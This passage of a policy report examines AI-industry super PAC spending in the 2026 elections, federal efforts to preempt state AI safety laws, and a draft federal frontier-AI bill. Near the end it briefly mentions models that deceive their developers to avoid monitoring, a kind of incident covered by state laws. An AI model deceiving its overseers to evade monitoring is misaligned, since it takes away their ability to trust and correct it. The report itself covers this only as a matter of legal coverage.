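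They may still have made their point to other legislators. Kovacevich described the network's message as a warning to anyone who *leads* a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill, and the network did not target him. Cautious legislators could conclude that they can safely co-sponsor a safety bill but not write one, which might mean that fewer such bills get written.

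### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Spending in the earlier primaries looked much more like an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. The Texas Tribune reported that by mid-March, AI super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, with over three quarters of it coming from Leading the Future's Republican arm. Three of the candidates it backed won Republican nominations for open seats.

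The network's money probably mattered most to one of them, Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. By late February the network had spent about $747,000 on him, nearly half of the advertising for him. In a crowded primary with no incumbent, that much advertising can make a little-known candidate familiar.

In another district, the network waited until Tom Sell had won 40% of the first-round vote, more than double any other candidate's share, and spent $579,000 supporting him in the first weeks of the runoff. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the strategy as electing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with the donors.

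Public First did much the same, though its choices matched its policy goals less closely. Its Republican arm spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, who told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to turn President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override many state laws, but Public First lists preserving states' authority among its priorities. Both networks seem willing to back candidates who might be grateful for the help without sharing their views.

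In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, more than it spent on any other candidate except Bores. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won a Republican nomination in another district. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers who want stricter rules, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent in November.

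Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean in the Illinois Democratic primaries. According to Fortune (2026), AI and crypto ads there promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and mentioned the industries only occasionally. In Texas, Leading the Future's network had praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior." The approach still drew plenty of criticism in Illinois. The crypto network Fairshake spent over $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary, but she won by nearly eight points.

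### State legislators and Scott Wiener

Scott Wiener, who wrote the best-known safety bill in the country, was also running for Congress. If Leading the Future wanted to punish sponsors of safety bills, he was an even more obvious target than Bores. Yet Bores accounted for almost all of the network's spending against candidates, and Wiener faced no comparable attack. The network may have thought that Wiener was too strong in San Francisco, or that making an example of one sponsor was enough.

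Spending on state legislative races is harder to connect to safety bills. A committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices in Texas, including the legislature and comptroller. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, and the legislature plans to take up data centers in 2027, so the company had good reason to spend there even if nobody proposed a catastrophic-risk bill.

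In early 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He continued to speak out, campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs," and won his June race for the state Senate. He told Axios that he would keep working on AI there. His win suggests that a Republican can defy the administration on this issue and still win an election, but it is weaker evidence about super PACs, because the pressure on his bill came from the White House.

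### The general election

Sledge reported that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash across its network. In the end it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become, which is probably part of the explanation. But a group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to stay out of races that decide control of Congress, since the winning party may resent it for funding ads for the other side.

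It spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of the AI money behind her range from $4.1 million, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the day after the election, to $5.2 million, in Citation Needed's later tally of the network's filings. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that Graham had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate they supported. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

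Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Leading the Future had given half its money to Republicans, so its candidates' losses are weak evidence that AI money hurt them. Republicans backed by Public First, the pro-safety network, lost too. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary campaign in Alabama, and he lost in November even though his district had been redrawn to favor Republicans.

Crypto super PACs did even worse. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, described several high-profile defeats. The most expensive was in Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. That money came from crypto, so Ohio voters were hardly punishing AI companies by electing him.

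The same caution applies to the safety side's best result. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who ran on AI regulation, unseated a Republican congressman. Public First had spent $600,000 against the incumbent, and a super PAC funded by Larsen had spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary. In a year like 2026, he might well have won without either group's spending.

Voters did, however, reject data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night, according to Stan. This suggests that Andrews's nickname for Graham was sensible politics, and the nickname may have lost Graham some votes. The ballot results are much weaker evidence that anyone voted on catastrophic risk. Rogelberg cited a survey from the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, though its importance had risen faster than any other issue's.

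Win rates don't show what the spending achieved either, because a donor can raise its win rate without changing any results by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake's spokesman boasted of a 92% success rate, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favorites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI networks also back favorites. Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary that he led by 15 to 20 points.

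A better test would compare the candidates these groups supported with similar candidates of the same party whom they didn't support. But with only one expensive Senate race and a handful of other contested seats, it would still be hard to tell the effect of AI money from luck.

### The donors' second thoughts

Leading the Future lost some of its expected funding before the general election. The network had said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. The second half never came, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift*.

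OpenAI employees had objected to the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Some gave their own money to the other side, and by early June Transformer had counted 21 donations from OpenAI employees to Bores, totaling $57,500. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that the company's chief strategy officer showed staff a draft blog post on June 1. The published post included the statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI."

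Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and that he had no plans to give more. In July, a group of employees said they would pool over $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance.

Brad Carson of Public First claimed that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Both groups benefit from taking credit, but Brockman's message fits the Guardrails Alliance's account better, since he focused on what the super PAC was doing to people at OpenAI. OpenAI had distanced itself before Bores lost in New York, so his loss can't have been the cause.

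Charles reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (2026) on October 5 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman was well placed to know how much trouble the spending had caused his company, but less well placed to know whether state legislators had quietly dropped their bills.

Andreessen and Horowitz did not back out, and the network's lead super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. At that point, Public First's three super PACs had only about $2.1 million left after spending heavily on Bores, though their parent nonprofit could give them more money.

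### Evidence on deterrence

Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Some politicians seem to have taken them as a warning. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes a remark that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing." Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers everywhere might become afraid of angering the industry. But Vandewalker was making a prediction, and a warning to politicians doesn't prove that they obeyed it.

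Deterrence should show up in bills that legislators weaken, abandon or never introduce. The RAISE Act is the best candidate for a bill weakened this way, but the evidence that the super PAC swayed Governor Hochul is the timing of one ad and an anonymous person's guess. Legislators had also been cutting back safety bills, including the RAISE Act, before the super PAC network existed.

Legislators in six states introduced catastrophic-risk bills in the 2026 session despite the network's threats. Illinois, one of the network's first four target states, enacted one the month after Bores lost. The other five states had passed nothing comparable by early July, but that is weak evidence of the super PACs' influence, because most bills fail in any year and OpenAI's support made the Illinois bill unusually easy to pass.

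The threat also seems to have weakened over the year. Someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Calvin said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the group. He has an incentive to say so, since legislators who believe him are more likely to sponsor Encode's bills, but the network's behavior supports his claim. It had tens of millions of dollars left after June and attacked no other candidate on a similar scale.

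Piper argued that the crypto industry's strategy fails for AI because voters care about AI and mostly ignore crypto. This explains why the attack on Bores drew so much attention, but Brown's victory in Ohio suggests that she overestimated how well the strategy works even for crypto. Fairshake had boasted of ending Brown's Senate career in 2024. Two years later he won a Senate seat again, despite the most expensive campaign the crypto industry had ever run. White thinks that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. They presumably have somewhat less reason to fear the network that copied it, too.

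There is no count of the bills that legislators considered and dropped. A state senator who decides against writing a safety bill has no reason to announce it, and if asked why, she may well give a more flattering reason than fear. Interviews with legislative staff, who draft many of these bills, would help, as would comparing legislators who hope to run for Congress with those who don't.

The 2027 sessions will be the first in which legislators can plan their bills knowing how the Bores race ended. If legislators who hope to run for higher office leave AI safety bills to colleagues who don't, that would be better evidence of deterrence than anything from 2026. A fall in the number of bills would be harder to interpret, since legislators may also hold back because they expect Congress or the courts to override their laws.

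## Blocking state laws without federal rules

An act of Congress could block AI safety laws in every state at once. Starting in May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried three times to block state AI laws without writing federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, House leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump then signed an executive order. By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on whether the order's legal theories could defeat a state law. The White House's clearest success against a catastrophic-risk bill came from a one-sentence memo to legislators in Utah.

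### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can therefore explicitly forbid states to regulate a subject, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

Courts sometimes find that a federal statute preempts state law even when the statute doesn't say so. Under field preemption, they conclude that federal regulation of a subject, such as the safety of nuclear plants, is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate. Under conflict preemption, they find a state law invalid because nobody could obey both that law and a federal one, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

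A federal agency's rule can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that rule. A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws would remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. According to AlgeriaTech, another firm, Ropes & Gray, concluded that neither field nor conflict preemption could succeed without a federal AI statute. That conclusion is slightly overstated, because a state AI law could still conflict with an older federal law on copyright or consumer protection.

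A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, as California does. With a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. With a ceiling, New York's deadline would no longer apply, and companies would have to meet only the 15-day one. Companies that complain about differing state laws therefore want a ceiling, since a floor would leave many of the differences in place.

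Congress has imposed a moratorium on state laws before. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and it renewed the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016. But the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can't order states not to pass laws. A preemption statute has to regulate private parties or give them rights. Congress could probably defend an AI moratorium as giving companies a right to be free of state rules, which is how the Court described the Airline Deregulation Act.

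A state faced with a condition on federal funds can keep its law by giving up the money. Congress may set such conditions if they are clear and related to the purpose of the spending, but an agency can't impose conditions that Congress didn't authorize. A lawsuit challenges one state's law at a time, and the plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional or preempted.

### The ten-year moratorium

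The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into its part of the Republican budget bill in May 2025. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems," a term that covers software for hiring, lending and similar decisions. The version that passed the House exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws with criminal penalties.

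The House passed the whole budget bill 215–214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

Supporters mostly complained about the number of state AI bills, which had exceeded a thousand that year. The moratorium would have blocked a law like SB 1047, but only because it blocked nearly all state AI regulation. No state had a catastrophic-risk law in force when the House voted. The moratorium's reference to automated decisions suggests that it was aimed more at discrimination laws like Colorado's. Andreessen Horowitz and several of the largest technology companies supported the moratorium, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it as too blunt.

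The Senate's rules then forced a change. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision in such a bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy, and a ban on enforcing state laws hardly affects the federal budget.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband money. The bill would add $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service, and states that took the new money would have to pause their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed this version. An equal split would have given each state $10 million, which California could easily have refused. Maria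 Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording might also endanger money from the original fund, and that money would have been much harder to give up.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety, people's names and likenesses, and deceptive business practices. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups and conservative critics objected that companies could use this phrase against the laws the compromise was supposed to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision.

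On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew it would fail. Still, opposition was broad. EPIC pointed to 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest groups, and 17 Republican governors had also written to Congress. One prominent Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, supported the moratorium.

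### The defense bill

By November 19, 2025, Republicans were looking for another bill to attach preemption to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to use the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year and members don't like to vote against. Trump supported the plan on social media, complaining about fifty sets of state rules and about states that he said were making AI "woke," but not about catastrophic-risk laws.

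Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, then announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI framework. That budget was larger than the $8.2 million the network spent against Alex Bores, which suggests that its donors cared at least as much about preemption as about punishing any one legislator.

The money did not win enough votes to block state laws through the defense bill, which needed Democratic support to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called taking AI regulation away from the states a subsidy to Big Tech. Scalise said in early December that Republicans would look for another bill to carry preemption, and Congress passed the defense act without it. House leaders never released an agreed text, so it is unclear what federal rules, if any, they would have offered in exchange.

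### The executive order

Trump's staff had already drafted an alternative, an executive order that leaked on November 19. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that the order would restrict broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. The draft also criticized SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation about catastrophe.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order Trump signed on December 11, dropped the passage about SB 53. It kept the criticism of Colorado's law, which Trump said might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. At least some of the drafters plainly had catastrophic-risk laws in mind, but they may have thought discrimination rules made a more popular target. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, had a formal role in most of the order's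 steps, including advising the Justice Department on which laws to challenge.

Several of those steps were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that federal agencies had missed three deadlines by more than a month.

| Step | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Attorney general created it on January 9 |
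| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still missing in late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Postponed in March and still unresolved in September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposal opened for comment on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not fall due while the list was missing |
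| Proposal for legislation | None | White House released a four-page framework on March 20 |

The missing Commerce list delayed the broadband funding cuts, which can apply only to states whose laws it names, and the FCC's deadline, which starts when the list is published. The task force doesn't have to wait for the list. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that the task force can sue on any legal basis the Justice Department can think of.

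The order's exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI limit only its proposal to Congress. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said that it wouldn't target laws protecting consumers and children (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). ZwillGen therefore overstated the exemption when it told its clients that the order explicitly exempted child safety from federal preemption efforts.

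The passages about disclosure are the greatest danger to catastrophic-risk laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish and report information. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An FCC disclosure standard could directly override state disclosure laws if the FCC had the authority to issue one. That authority is doubtful because Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, and making an AI model isn't obviously communication.

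The FTC's theory is much less of a threat to state safety laws. The FTC argues that a discrimination law may require a developer to change a model's accurate answers, and that selling the altered model would deceive customers. On this theory, the state law must give way because federal law prohibits deception. But if the developer told its customers about the changes, it is hard to see who would be deceived. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law at all. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado's law, its theory would be hard to apply to SB 53, which doesn't require a model to give any particular answer.

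According to S&P Global, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy wrote a letter asking for action against New York's RAISE Act, a catastrophic-risk law. They argued that it made New York a "de facto national regulator." The Justice Department's best-known court filings, however, concern discrimination in Colorado and sexual images in Minnesota.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

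xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. The department's announcement, Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit, rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It alleged that Colorado was making companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or between the sexes while excusing some deliberate discrimination meant to increase diversity. This is an argument about discrimination, and winning it would do little to help companies challenge SB 53.

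Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because the legislature might soon replace the law. In the joint motion, which StateScoop quoted, Weiser promised not to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it. A magistrate judge agreed within days. The judge's order also protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to two weeks after a future decision on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

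Polis signed a narrower law on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The administration therefore got much of what it wanted, but no ruling it could use against other states.

It is debatable how much the administration influenced Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 law. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) attributed the replacement partly to pressure from the administration. But Polis had supported the moratorium a year earlier, and his working group proposed a much narrower law on March 17, before xAI sued. He probably would have tried to weaken the law anyway, though the lawsuit made it easier for legislators to agree. The FTC's July proposal still used the 2024 law as its main example, although Colorado had already repealed it, as Sequeira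 (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Minnesota defended its law more firmly. The state banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, August 2026). The filing seems to conflict with the White House's promise to leave consumer and child protection alone.

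A federal judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state," Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. xAI appealed. The ruling didn't settle whether the ban is constitutional, and it has even less bearing on laws about catastrophic risk.

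### The broadband money

The order targeted "non-deployment" funds, the BEAD money left after states have paid to build networks. States hoped to spend it on job training and library connections, for example. About $21 billion was at stake nationwide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was supposed to publish the conditions in March but asked for more time.

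In September the agency explained how states could use some of their remaining money, but it left the non-deployment funds unresolved, StateScoop reported. So the government had delayed the money without publicly cutting off any state for its AI laws. New Mexico, for example, was waiting for $293 million, about 43% of its total BEAD funding, according to News From The States.

A delay that affects every state gives a state little reason to repeal its AI law, since repeal wouldn't bring the money sooner. The delay may still make officials cautious. New Mexico's broadband office checked whether the state's AI laws might cost it the funds, which is probably the kind of response the White House hoped for. But about 160 legislators in other states, from both parties, asked the Commerce Department to release the money, according to Telecompetitor.

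Any cutoff would also face a legal challenge. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argued in a March letter that Congress had deliberately let states use the money in a broad range of ways and that NTIA couldn't narrow that range. The order restricted funding only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," which suggests its drafters foresaw the objection.

California has shown that a state can take BEAD money and dispute the terms afterward. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the state accepted $1.4 billion while promising to stand by its net neutrality laws, which the program forbids. That dispute is about how internet providers treat traffic, but California could try the same approach with SB 53.

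### Pressure on Republican states

The White House did better with Republican legislators, whom it could reach without going to court. In a memo to Utah lawmakers, it said in a single sentence that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill, and the bill stalled. Fiefia had modeled the bill on the New York and California laws, so the White House was directly opposing a catastrophic-risk bill. It didn't have to explain what was wrong with the bill or which federal law the bill violated.

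Florida's legislature divided over the same issue. DeSantis wanted an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots, but the state House refused to take it up. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, said that Trump wanted the federal government to regulate AI. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't doing so.

These cases are the best evidence that the executive order, or at least the attitude behind it, stopped state laws. But Republicans didn't give up on regulating AI, and Axios described the White House's calls to legislators as "whack-a-mole." Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all passed chatbot laws in 2026, and Levy reported that state legislators introduced more AI bills than the year before.

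Democratic states had less reason to heed Trump's threat. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois safety bill, said of it, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." Illinois Republicans ignored the threat too, and the bill passed almost unanimously.

### The patchwork argument

Trump, Cruz and Leading the Future have all relied on the argument that fifty states shouldn't each regulate AI in their own way. In full, it runs roughly like this:

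1. States are passing many AI laws that differ from one another.
2. A company that offers a model nationwide has to comply with all of them.
3. This costs much more than complying with one set of rules, especially for a startup.
4. The federal government should therefore block the state laws, even if Congress has not yet written its own.

States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. But a law on political deepfakes and a law on health insurance don't create conflicting duties for the same company just because both concern AI.

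Catastrophic-risk laws differ much less than the total suggests. Only three states have them, New York copied most of its law from California, and Illinois borrowed from both before adding an independent audit. As an illustration, if complying with the first state's law cost a company $2 million a year and each similar law added 5% of that, complying in ten states would cost $2.9 million a year. Complying with ten completely different laws at $2 million each would cost $20 million. The cost argument against state laws becomes much stronger if the laws start to diverge, as Illinois's has slightly with its audit requirement.

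The claim that companies must comply with every state's laws is mostly right for rules on training and testing models, since developers don't want to train a separate model for each state. It is less true of chatbot notices, which a company can limit to users in the states that require them.

Evans and Langworthy's complaint that New York sets the rules for the whole country partly contradicts the patchwork argument. If it does, companies can follow New York's law and ignore the differences among other states' laws. The problem is then that people in Texas and Ohio live under rules made by legislators they didn't elect. That is a fair democratic objection, but the courts haven't given it much weight. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised almost all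 of the pigs.

The cost to startups is a weak reason to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which place hardly any duties on most of them. It is a better objection to state laws on chatbots and hiring software. Even in those areas, a moratorium wouldn't give companies a single set of rules, because states could still enforce their general consumer laws. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The attorneys general sued under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which the House moratorium would probably have left in force.

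The last step of the argument is the weakest, because differing state rules are a reason for one national rule, but a moratorium doesn't create one. Child-safety groups made this point about the 2025 bill, and so did Blackburn when she withdrew from the compromise. She said Congress shouldn't block state protections before it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online.

Supporters of a moratorium can answer that states will keep adding laws while Congress argues, and that companies will have already spent money on compliance by the time it agrees. This argument would be more persuasive if Congress seemed close to agreement. Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law they pass must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. A moratorium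 could easily outlast several attempts to replace it with federal rules.

### The race with other countries

The national-security argument starts with the claim that the United States is in a race for AI supremacy, usually understood as a race with China. Trump's order describes such a race and concludes that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." State officials who defend their laws rarely deny that Chinese developers are serious competitors.

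Supporters of the state laws deny that those laws are slowing American companies down. The executive order gives no example of a model that a state law delayed or a company that moved abroad. The only law it cites as an example is Colorado's, and its objection there concerns whether models would give accurate answers. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so any delay it causes is likely to be small. SB 1047's ban on risky releases might have caused a serious delay, but California never enacted it.

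Another weakness in the argument is that some safety rules might strengthen the country even if they slow developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against the theft of model weights, because a foreign government that steals them gets the benefit of the training run for almost nothing. The disasters these laws address, such as biological attacks and the sabotage of power grids, are also national-security problems.

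Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri more bluntly reject the idea that what is good for AI companies is good for the country. They see the companies as a threat to workers and children, and the argument about competing with China as an excuse to avoid regulation. They may underrate that competition, but their opposition explains why a Republican president couldn't get a Republican Congress to pass preemption in 2025.

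A better version of the national-security argument is that state legislators lack the classified information needed to judge these risks. California's legislators can't know what foreign governments are building or how an enemy might use a stolen model. A federal agency could know both and test models before their release. Trump's order didn't assign that job to anyone. The closest it came was the FCC's disclosure standard, which had to wait for the Commerce Department's list.

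## Blocking state laws in exchange for federal safety rules

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would set binding federal safety rules for AI companies in exchange for a three-year block on state laws about how those companies develop their models. Trump's executive order had not offered such rules. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of the block on state laws, and one ran ads to pressure Trahan. Other people who worry about the same risks thought the groups had refused too quickly.

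### What each side would get

Under this exchange, AI companies would get a single set of national rules. Safety advocates, who get nothing in return under a moratorium, would get federal requirements that the government could enforce against frontier developers.

An advocate deciding whether to accept such a deal has to weigh the new federal duties against the state duties they would replace and those that states would have added before the override ended. More is lost under a broad override, because it can block state laws on children or discrimination as well as those on catastrophes. An end date limits the loss, but Congress might extend the override, as it did with the ban on internet taxes. Federal duties are also worth little if only a reluctant federal agency can enforce them.

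The White House was more interested in blocking state AI laws than in imposing federal safety requirements. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* described its March 2026 framework as a template for a law preempting state rules that conflicted with Trump's AI policy. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

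The Trump administration's attitude had begun to change in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Charlie Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), a commentary for LawAI, that senior officials had even considered requiring companies to get a license before releasing a frontier model. The order Trump signed just before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out was much milder, setting up voluntary government reviews of new models. Mythos also helped persuade Trahan to work with Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner.

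### What the draft would have required

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model with over $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. One with over $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor. McGuireWoods told its clients in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that most companies that merely use AI would have no duties under these provisions.

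The audits were the most ambitious part of the draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke their licenses. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million. Auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. California's SB 53 does not require the second check.

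A company's precautions would count as "good enough" if a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. It could pass if an auditor believed it would bring $5 billion in benefits. A company would have a strong incentive to submit a generous estimate of the benefits, and most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

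The table compares the draft with the three state laws, mostly following the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Provision | Federal draft | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Same |
| Report with each new model | Developers with over $50 million in revenue | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
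| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Theft of model weights, failed safeguards or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt | Most kinds require actual harm; some deception by a model counts | Same as California | Same as California |
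| Independent audit | Every six months, by a federally licensed auditor | None | None | Yes, but no licensing of auditors |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report violations of federal AI law | Protected; large developers need an anonymous channel | No special protection | Protected, with an anonymous channel |
| Ownership filings | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Power to write detailed rules | Commerce Department | None | Department of Financial Services | None stated |
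| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The draft's fines could be lower or higher than the states', depending on whether a company breaks many rules briefly or one rule for a long time. The Future of Privacy Forum thought they might be weaker, because several violations on one day could cost more under state law. But a single violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million under the draft, while under SB 53 it might cost only $1 million if a court treated it as one violation.

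The draft also fixed a weakness in SB 53 by requiring developers to report stolen model weights without waiting for someone to be hurt. But it left out models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring, which the state laws include. It also placed no requirements on a forty-person company that had trained a $120 million model but had less than $50 million in revenue. SB 53 requires at least a basic report from that company, and the override would have removed that requirement for three years.

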